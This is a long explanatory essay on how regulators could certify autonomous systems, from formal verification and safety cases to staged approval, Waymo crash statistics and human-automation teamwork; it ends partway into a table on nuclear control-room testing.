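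Rules are well suited to model checking, in which a program explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach. If the model can break a requirement, the program prints a sequence of steps that does so. Suppose a robot must never move while a detector reports a person in its path. The program might find that a remote operator's "go" command cancels the stop if it arrives a moment after the robot halts. A tester could run the robot for months without sending the command at that moment. According to Fisher and colleagues, engineers have used model checking on wheel brakes, air traffic control systems and communication protocols.

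Control loops involve continuous quantities such as speed and distance, which are harder to check exhaustively. Engineers can instead use theorem proving, in which an expert writes a proof and a computer checks each step. They could prove, for example, that the robot always stops within a certain distance, given its maximum speed and minimum braking.

For the principles layer, Fisher and colleagues recommend software with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so that engineers can check why it chooses an action. In their example, a car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in its records or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The car's speed is the same in both cases, but only the first is clearly a fault.

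Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out" because the result depends on the accuracy of both the model and the requirement. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by checking the actual program instead of a model, but that is slower and more complex. A realistic industrial system is usually too large to check all at once, so engineers must divide it into parts and prove that the results for the parts hold for the whole. Traffic laws and aviation rules are written for people, so Fisher and colleagues would like regulators to publish them in a logical form that software can use.

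The hardest part is getting from the real world to the symbolic description. A proof that the robot stops whenever either detector reports a person does not cover a person whom both detectors miss. Engineers can prove some things about a learned detector, but much less than a safety case needs.

Consider a very simple detector that multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a learned weight and reports a person if the total is above zero. For one photograph of a pedestrian, the total is 2. The sizes of all the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs, add up to 150. If no pixel changes by more than 0.01, the total can fall by at most

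150 × 0.01 = 1.5,

so it stays above zero and the detector must still report a person. This is a genuine proof, and it covers every slightly altered version of that photograph. If pixels can change by 0.02, however, the total could fall by 3, and the guarantee disappears. A different coat would change many pixels by far more than that. Calculating such limits for a real neural network is much harder, and the result still applies only to images close to the ones that engineers start from.

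Engineers can prove more when each input has a clear physical meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental set of neural networks that advised drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network received five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. This let the researchers state requirements that covered a whole range of situations, for example that a network must not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They proved that most of the networks met this requirement. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for a network that processes camera images, because no formula specifies which images contain a pedestrian.

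A monitor can catch some errors while the robot is working, for example by stopping it when its camera and laser sensor disagree. Fisher and colleagues call this runtime verification and warn that it is not enough for requirements the system must never violate, because the monitor may detect a violation only after it has happened. A safety case for learned perception therefore has to rely on statistical tests, with proofs covering what the robot does after it detects something.

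### The UN and EU driving rules

The UN rules for automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026 require a maker's safety case to demonstrate that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The maker must also show that its simulations are credible before using them as evidence. The January draft required the system to match a competent and "careful" human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reported. The UN forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still apply to vehicles without a driver's controls, according to WAM.

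Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. If adopted, it would enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The identical text under the 1998 agreement has no direct force in any country. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each government must put it through its own rule-making.

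Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A delivery robot on a pavement would normally fall outside it.

The European Union has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since September 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 lets national authorities type-approve these vehicles for specific uses, such as shuttles on set routes and automated parking. The authority audits the maker's safety management, examines the design and the risk analysis, and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. The maker must also report on safety after approval.

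The regulation gives at most one death per ten million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable risk. Showing this from experience would take about 30 million hours without a death. Under the scheme, makers could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year until the limits began to change in 2026. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. An authority that has to decide before the vehicles enter service must therefore rely mostly on other evidence.

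In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements, also in force, for automated valet parking, in which an empty car finds its own parking space. The Commission intends to lift the limit of 1,500 for this use first. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Testers place an object at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, in the middle of a parking space, and at the top and bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops.

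The maker has some influence over how hard this test is, because it specifies the size of the test object. The object represents the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A maker whose car had trouble detecting toddlers could specify a larger object. The approval authority has ways to prevent this, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios. It would need to check the maker's choice against the people who use the car park, including small children.

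### Aviation standards for machine learning

Aviation has no finished standard for learned components. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation that develops standards for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee to write one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Once it is published, authorities can accept it as a way of meeting their rules, but it will not be a law.

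The draft treats the learned model and its data processing as one unit with defined boundaries, so that engineers can use the existing standards for the rest of the aircraft. Developers must set requirements for training data quality and model performance, and decide how much error the system can tolerate. These steps replace the usual tracing from requirement to code.

The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and then stop learning. Engineers may use it only up to Level C, the level for software whose failure could significantly increase the pilots' workload. Higher levels cover more dangerous failures, so engineers could not use it for a learned component whose error could by itself open a thrust reverser in flight. Level C also assumes that pilots can take on the extra work. On an aircraft without a pilot, the same error could have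 worse consequences and put the software in a higher level, so the standard may be least useful where a machine replaces the whole crew.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, covering assurance, ethics and how people work with AI. In September 2026 it had not yet responded to the public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A newer discussion document (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August, extends the agency's guidance to what it calls advanced automation and to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

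### What authorities have already approved

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s. When Paris opened its driverless Line 14 in 1998, engineers had mathematically proved that the safety software, about 86,000 lines of code, met its specification. The developers reported that later tests found no errors in it. This was possible because a train on that line has to interpret very little. Doors along the platform edge keep people off the track, the signalling system locates the other trains, and stopping usually makes a train safe.

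An emergency landing system has to make more choices. The FAA certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020, first for a small Piper aircraft. If the pilot becomes unable to fly, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses a runway after comparing weather, fuel and terrain, warns air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the engine. In December 2025 it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, in the first real emergency it handled from start to finish. The pilots were conscious and decided to leave it in control.

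Autoland locates runways using a database and satellite navigation, so it needs no camera to recognise them. Air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of its way. The human benchmark is also low, because the alternative is often a passenger who has never flown a plane. A system that flew less well than a professional pilot could therefore still save lives.

China's aviation authority went further in October 2023, when it gave a type certificate to the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot. The authority had written special conditions for it because the existing rules assumed a pilot. In March 2025 it certified two companies to operate the aircraft commercially. The EH216-S has 16 propellers and can stay in the air if some fail. Staff in a control centre monitor its flights, which follow short routes that the operator sets beforehand. Engineers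 could therefore specify these flights in advance much more fully than a taxi journey through a city.

In November 2022, the German authorities approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a garage at Stuttgart airport. Sensors in the garage monitor the driving lanes and guide the car, which can stop at any time. Pedestrians also use the garage, so engineers could not keep people away from the vehicles as they did on the metro. They made the task easier by limiting the car's speed and placing sensors where its own might not reach.

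Regulators have also approved learned components. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and determines, without a doctor, whether the patient should see a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. A standard camera takes every photograph, and specialists can establish the right answer for comparison. The software can prompt for another photograph if the first is poor, and it does not have to produce a result within a second.

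In most of these cases, the makers or operators controlled the surroundings, so the machine faced few surprises. A robotaxi company can do some of this by mapping its streets and avoiding bad weather, but it cannot put doors along the kerb to keep people off the road. A robotaxi's safety case therefore depends much more on how well the car recognises people, which is also the hardest part for engineers to prove.

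### When the argument is wrong

The main objection to safety cases is that an argument can be well organised and still be wrong, especially if its author wants to sell the product. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft that was supposed to identify such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The review found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the case without checking it properly.

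Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format itself encourages such mistakes. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would ask engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of this and propose changes to how engineers write them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want engineers to record every serious reason for doubting a claim, which they call a defeater, and either resolve it with evidence or state that it remains. In the robot's safety case, the loose plug that might disable both detectors would stay listed as a defeater until someone traced the wiring. This makes known doubts harder to hide but doesn't address those nobody has raised.

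Independent reviewers may raise more doubts, but only if they have enough expertise, time and access, and can reject the case. An examiner who watches a driving test needs less specialised knowledge and can see a collision directly. But a maker can influence an examination too, as Google did when it chose the route for its Nevada road test. A written safety case at least records the maker's assumptions, whereas a pass certificate shows only that the robot once stopped for an examiner. If the robot hits someone on a steep street, investigators can use the safety case to check whether the maker considered slopes and what evidence it had.

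An authority could combine the two methods by reading the safety case first, identifying the weakest claims, and testing those without telling the maker in advance which ones it had chosen. For the delivery robot, an examiner might take a mattress, a child-sized dummy and a wheelchair to the steepest street in the district. A failure would disprove the maker's claim, however well argued. A pass would be more convincing than an ordinary demonstration because the examiner would have chosen the conditions in which the robot seemed most likely to fail.

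## Approval in stages, judged by results in service

Examiners can test only for dangers that someone has thought of, so some researchers doubt that any examination or safety case can show that a machine is safe before its release. They would put it into service gradually and expand what it is allowed to do as results come in.

Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit policy institute, made this case to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). She said that nobody had a practical and sound way to test autonomous vehicles, and compared them with airbags. In 1977 NHTSA expected airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year, but they saved only 8,369 in total between 1987 and 2001. Carmakers did not have to fit them to every new car until the end of the 1990s, and few people had foreseen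 how many drivers would start wearing seat belts, which reduced the added benefit of airbags.

Early airbags also killed people. NHTSA attributed 291 deaths to airbags between 1990 and July 2008. The danger came partly from the performance standard, which required a bag forceful enough to protect an unbelted adult man. That much force could kill a child or a small woman, which became clear only after millions of people had airbags in their cars.

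### Trials modelled on medicine

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, Alex John London and David Danks, both then at Carnegie Mellon University, propose a staged procedure like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new drugs. They note that a driver using cruise control decides, almost without noticing, whether a steady speed suits the road. An autonomous car has to recognise its situation for itself, and a standard like the one for brakes can't test this ability because it fixes the conditions beforehand.

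Under London and Danks's scheme, the regulator would approve the vehicle together with the maker's assumptions about where it will work and what it will meet there. They call this combination an ensemble. If a lorry that carries parcels from an airport to a few depots is instead used to deliver to any address in a city, that is a different ensemble and needs new evidence, even if the lorry's hardware and software have not changed.

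| Phase | What happens | What the maker must learn or show |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase testing | Simulation and controlled trials, in which engineers vary the conditions until the vehicle fails | Where the vehicle works, where it starts to fail, and a model that predicts both |
| Transitional testing | Closely monitored driving on real roads, in easy conditions first | That it recognises and handles the situations the model predicts, and which others it meets |
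| Confirmatory testing | Monitored work in the intended area, at first under trained engineers | How reliable it is over an adequate period in conditions that nobody controls |

If the airport lorry meets a closed road during early testing, the maker must either teach it to find another route or restrict it to days when its usual roads are open. In the transitional phase, testers would deliberately send it through roadworks, heavy rain and dense traffic. London and Danks, like Cummings, give little weight to a claim of two million accident-free miles, because the vehicle may have driven most of them on easy roads. If engineers change the system after a failure, it may have to repeat part of the testing.

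The transitional phase would end only when the maker believes the vehicle is ready and the regulator agrees. The regulator could block sales, demand all the data from design and testing, keep monitoring after approval, and order changes. It would consult the public before setting benchmarks, such as a tolerable accident rate, and approve each vehicle only for the conditions in which that vehicle had met the benchmarks. Rea's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* describes an earlier version of the plan, which put trained human "co-pilots" in the vehicles during their first trials on real roads.

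London and Danks accept that staged approval would slow development. They think the delay is worthwhile, as it is with drugs, because buyers cannot judge the product themselves and a bad one can kill. They also expect good makers to benefit, since a careless competitor's crashes could turn the public against every driverless car. They are less hopeful about the politics, because the benefits would be spread over millions of people while the costs would fall on a few companies with a strong reason to resist or to influence the regulator.

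### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The comparison with drug approval works best for rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of finding no such case. Drug regulators therefore continue to collect reports of harm after approval, when many more people take the drug. An authority that certifies robotaxis would have the same reason to keep monitoring them in service.

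Drug trials also have an advantage over road trials because researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so the two groups are alike in other respects. Nobody assigns journeys at random to robotaxis and human drivers, so analysts have to build a comparison group afterwards from police records. Much of the dispute about robotaxi safety concerns how they do it.

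Unlike a drug, a car's software also keeps changing after its trials. Waymo, the robotaxi company, pools the crashes from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few miles for each. Most of its miles are recent, so the pooled figure mostly describes recent software, but it could hide a fault introduced by the latest update.

Consent is a harder problem. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a cyclist beside an experimental car has not been told the risks, agreed to take them or been given the right to withdraw. London and Danks note that Cummings had raised this concern, and they call it legitimate. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator with the power to stop a trial protects the public better than the present system does.

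That power could reduce the harm, but it isn't consent. A closer medical precedent is emergency research. American rules let researchers test some treatments on unconscious patients without their consent if the patients might benefit directly. The researchers must also consult the community and announce the trial beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the results. A city could hold similar consultations before a road trial. The benefit condition is harder to meet, because the passenger benefits from the ride but a nearby cyclist mostly bears risk, at least until the car has proved safer than the driver it replaces.

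Society already imposes some risk of this kind. Kalra points out that teenagers need practice to become good drivers and endanger others while they get it. An autonomous fleet can offset the risk faster, since one car's mistake can lead to a correction in all of them. She also describes shadow mode, a way to gather evidence without exposing anyone to danger. Software in an ordinary car determines what it would do while a person drives, and engineers compare its decisions with the driver's. This method cannot show how other people would have reacted to the software's decisions, because the car never carries them out.

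### How many miles a clean record needs

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is then e⁻ʳⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record of length n would be less than 5%. This is the basis of the rule of three. Dividing 3 by a target rate gives the distances and times in the table below.

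Kalra gives the American rates for 2015 as 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because it counts each driver in a fatal crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. It also excludes motorways.

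| Target | Rate | Needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| US road deaths, 2015 | 1.12 per 100 million miles | 268 million miles |
| Drivers in fatal crashes, four urban areas, 2021–2024 | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 136 million miles |
| US road injuries, 2015 | 78 per 100 million miles | 3.8 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

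The first result, 268 million miles, is close to the 275 million that Cummings cited from RAND. A single fatal crash during the trial would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles, even if the car was not to blame. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.6 billion miles at the 2015 rate. Proving a small improvement takes even more driving, as in Cummings's example of a 10% improvement, which required 25 billion miles. Kalra therefore estimates that testing takes hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the tester wants to prove.

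This method cannot practically show that an aircraft meets the aviation target. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to complete three billion hours. Kalra reports that US airlines flew more than 7.6 billion miles in 2014 without a death. That record can only show that the rate is below about 0.39 deaths per billion miles, so it could not have proved even the airlines' 2011 to 2014 average of 0.29. Certifying a pilotless airliner would therefore need to rely on design evidence far more than certifying a robotaxi does.

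Kalra judged that the test fleets of 2017 would need tens or hundreds of years to cover the distances required for cars. Waymo says its fleet has since reached more than four million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would cover 268 million miles in about 15 months. Kalra had predicted that safety would be easy to demonstrate once the cars were in wide use, but that evidence would come only after the decision to release them.

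Approval in stages makes that decision less dangerous. Suppose an authority first allows a car to drive four million miles without knowing that it is twice as dangerous as human drivers. At the rates that Teoh and colleagues found on city streets, human drivers would be in about six injury crashes over that distance, and this car would be in about 12. That is enough to alarm a regulator, while the expected number of fatal crashes is still only 0.18. Over a billion miles, the same car would be in about 44 fatal crashes.

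This reasoning assumes that injuries are a good guide to deaths, and similar assumptions have failed in medicine. In 1989, American researchers halted part of a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats after heart attacks. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats as intended, but more of the patients who took them died than of those who did not.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for some of these comparisons. The table compares the company's own figures with those from an independent study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The study appeared in July 2026 as a preprint that had not passed peer review. The ranges in brackets are the study's 95% confidence intervals.

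| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes serious enough to report to the police | 68% fewer (60–75%) | Not among its headline figures |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer (68–89%) | 82% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag opened | Not compared | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Not compared | 95% fewer |

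Both analyses use the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file with NHTSA, and both had to make these comparable with police records. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports. They reduced 1,692 records from several companies to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the doors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. Those 64 gave a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

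Waymo avoids most of this judgement by focusing on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records contain. For its comparison with human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the count of injury crashes for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported to police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

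A fair comparison also requires counting crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, the US has 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the lower figure would make a robotaxi look much worse than it is.

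The choice of area can matter even more. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 human injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes it is 1.33, the same figure that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and theirs is 1.27. The correction explains only part of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets it serves, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but its estimate for San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo's current injury rate there, 0.67, would still be 47% below the IIHS figure.

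Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has held steady as its fleet has grown. It was 82% at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 82% again at 220 million. The method has passed peer review in three papers, but the dashboard figures are newer than the latest of these, which appeared in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles.

The gains differ by type of crash. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and seven with pedestrians, where it predicts 93. The gain was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against a predicted 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but there were so few of these crashes that the difference could be due to chance.

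### Objections to the comparison

About half the Waymos in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes had nobody inside who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used reports from every company to estimate how much empty cars affect crash severity. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That percentage applies to how severe crashes are once they happen, not to the reduction in the number of injury crashes.

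Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars, and that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries, which suggests that empty seats are not the main explanation. Some of the benefit from empty seats is also real, since fewer people are in danger, but Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel it by adding traffic.

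Another weakness is that the companies write the crash reports. Jang used a language model to identify from the text which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang concludes that the model's answers shifted towards the operator's framing. The three IIHS researchers may have been less influenced by it, but they read the same kind of text.

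The researchers' own check gives a sense of how much the result depends on their judgement. In 16% of the crashes they considered too minor to report, the company's filing mentioned police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 49 of the excluded crashes. Adding all of them would cut Waymo's advantage from 68% to about 44%, though this is a harsh test because police may attend a crash without writing a report.

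Other critics think average human driving is too low a standard. A Streetsblog USA (2026) headline about the IIHS study called that bar "way too low". The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Kalra notes that alcohol played a part in 29% of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues reply that it is legitimate to compare a robotaxi either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive, though the two comparisons answer different questions. They also say that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not make a deployment "safe". These points do not determine which standard the law should choose.

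Analysts have tried a few stricter comparisons. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving newer cars with modern safety equipment. Insurance claims also give some indication of who was responsible for a crash, which crash counts do not. Waymo carried out the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent. A crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate because no one has good figures for how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

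All these results describe one company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, crashed more often per mile than Waymo. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. NHTSA later found that Cruise had failed to report the crash fully. Staged approval based on results in service depends on companies reporting their bad results.

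American law doesn't yet require companies to report enough information for approval in stages. They must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes detailed mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. IIHS president David Harkey, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but judged the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and place, and to state who or what was driving just before each impact.

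### Injuries and deaths

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers is now strong for the cities and years it covers. Two groups using different methods found reductions of about 80%, and Waymo's cars have been in about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from its benchmark. Errors in the benchmark could change the size of that gap but are unlikely to remove it. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Because three is a small count, chance could put the true reduction anywhere from 85% to 99%.

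With this many miles, an authority could also catch some faults quickly. Waymo's fleet drives roughly four million miles a week and has about 2.7 injury crashes over that distance. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 27 injury crashes in five weeks instead of 13, and monitors would probably notice.

Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge robotaxis on millions of miles of data, not on a viral video or an isolated incident. That is right for estimating a crash rate, but a single incident can reveal a fault that exists in every copy of the software. American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The crash barely changes the average, but it could expose a weakness around schools that an authority would want corrected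 before another crash.

It is still unclear whether driverless Waymos have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They had none in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. At the human rate, about 1.1 would have been expected, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical finding on deaths, and its safety page doesn't count fatal crashes separately. The page lists three serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones, so at most three crashes can have been fatal. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three was fatal, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. With one fatal crash, the bound would be about 1.7, and with two it would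 be 2.3, slightly above the human rate. A fatal crash counts even if the robotaxi was not at fault, such as when a speeding driver hits a stationary one.

Waymo's researchers also gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software doesn't repeat the mistakes that commonly kill people, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

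The record also comes mostly from slower roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles. Under London and Danks's scheme, the same car on a freeway is a new ensemble, so an authority would restart monitoring there with a small fleet, however good the record on city streets.

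## Certifying the people and the machine together

A robotaxi's crash record depends on people as well as software. Remote staff respond to the car's requests for guidance, and technicians clean its sensors. Examinations and safety cases usually focus on the car. Some safety researchers think an authority should instead certify the joint system, the machine together with the people who operate it, because many failures arise from how the two interact.

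Certifying people and machines separately can be misleading. Suppose an autopilot gets into trouble once in 1,000 hours, and the pilot rescues the aircraft nine times out of ten. Together they have one accident in 10,000 hours. Engineers then improve the autopilot so that it gets into trouble only once in 10,000 hours. The pilot now gets much less practice and succeeds only half the time. The pair has one accident in 20,000 hours, so a tenfold improvement in the autopilot has only halved the accident rate. An authority that had measured the pilot's skill with the old autopilot would have expected one accident in 100,000 hours.

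### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing mainly about industrial plants, observed that engineers may regard operators as unreliable and try to design them out of the system. The operators keep whatever tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

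Taking over from the automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The automation also tends to hand over control when something is wrong with the plant, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

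Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency does not have that time.

Monitoring the automation is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can signal problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The automation may also compensate for a fault, which hides the fault until the compensation fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and from more information, its supervisor cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

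Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise in a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought that failures which develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

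An authority that accepts this argument cannot set operators' training requirements permanently. If a software update makes emergencies ten times rarer, operators may need more simulator hours, even though the machine has improved.

### Testing cockpit equipment with crews

Aviation authorities already assess some equipment together with its users. The eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, a rule from 2013, requires makers of large aeroplanes to show that trained crews can safely do every task they use the cockpit equipment for. The equipment must behave predictably, give the crew clear information and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the mistakes a maker can reasonably expect. This last requirement does not cover clumsy manual flying, recklessness, malice or actions under duress.

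The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives guidance on how to comply. The maker lists the crew's tasks and identifies which features are novel, complex or closely connected to other systems, since these need the most scrutiny. It may show that a simple feature complies by using drawings or a comparison with equipment the FAA has already approved. For harder cases, it has pilots use the equipment in a mock-up, a simulator or the aircraft. In what the FAA calls a test, the equipment must match the final design and an official normally attends.

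Suppose a maker swaps the route-entry keypad for a touchscreen. Testers might ask a crew to enter a diversion in simulated turbulence, then set off an engine warning halfway through. They would record any wrong entries, how long the crew took to notice them, and what happened to the aircraft in the meantime. The FAA and the maker agree case by case on what evidence is enough. After a mistake, the crew must still have the information and control they need to keep flying safely and land.

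The FAA allows the maker to assume that the crew is qualified and has trained on the equipment. This is reasonable because an untrained person's mistakes reveal little about a cockpit's design. But it also lets a maker blame errors caused by a poor design on a lack of training. The guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which covers the European version of the rule, acknowledges that authorities sometimes accepted designs known to cause errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate. EASA now considers that reasoning often inappropriate.

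Regulators also have to update the guidance as equipment changes. In August 2026 the FAA was seeking comments on a draft that covers touchscreens and speech recognition and would replace its 15-year-old advice on cockpit controls, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026).

### Rehearsing an accident in a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry tests the whole control room at once, a process the NRC calls integrated system validation. Operator crews handle normal work, equipment failures and accidents in a realistic simulator. The test covers the displays, alarms, written procedures, staffing and training.

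One suitable scenario is a burst tube in a steam generator, where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Radioactive water leaks through the tube into the clean supply. The crew must work out which generator is leaking, isolate it and lower the pressure that drives the leak. Testers can make this harder by disabling a radiation monitor. The table shows typical measures, with invented limits.

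| What testers measure | How they measure it | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
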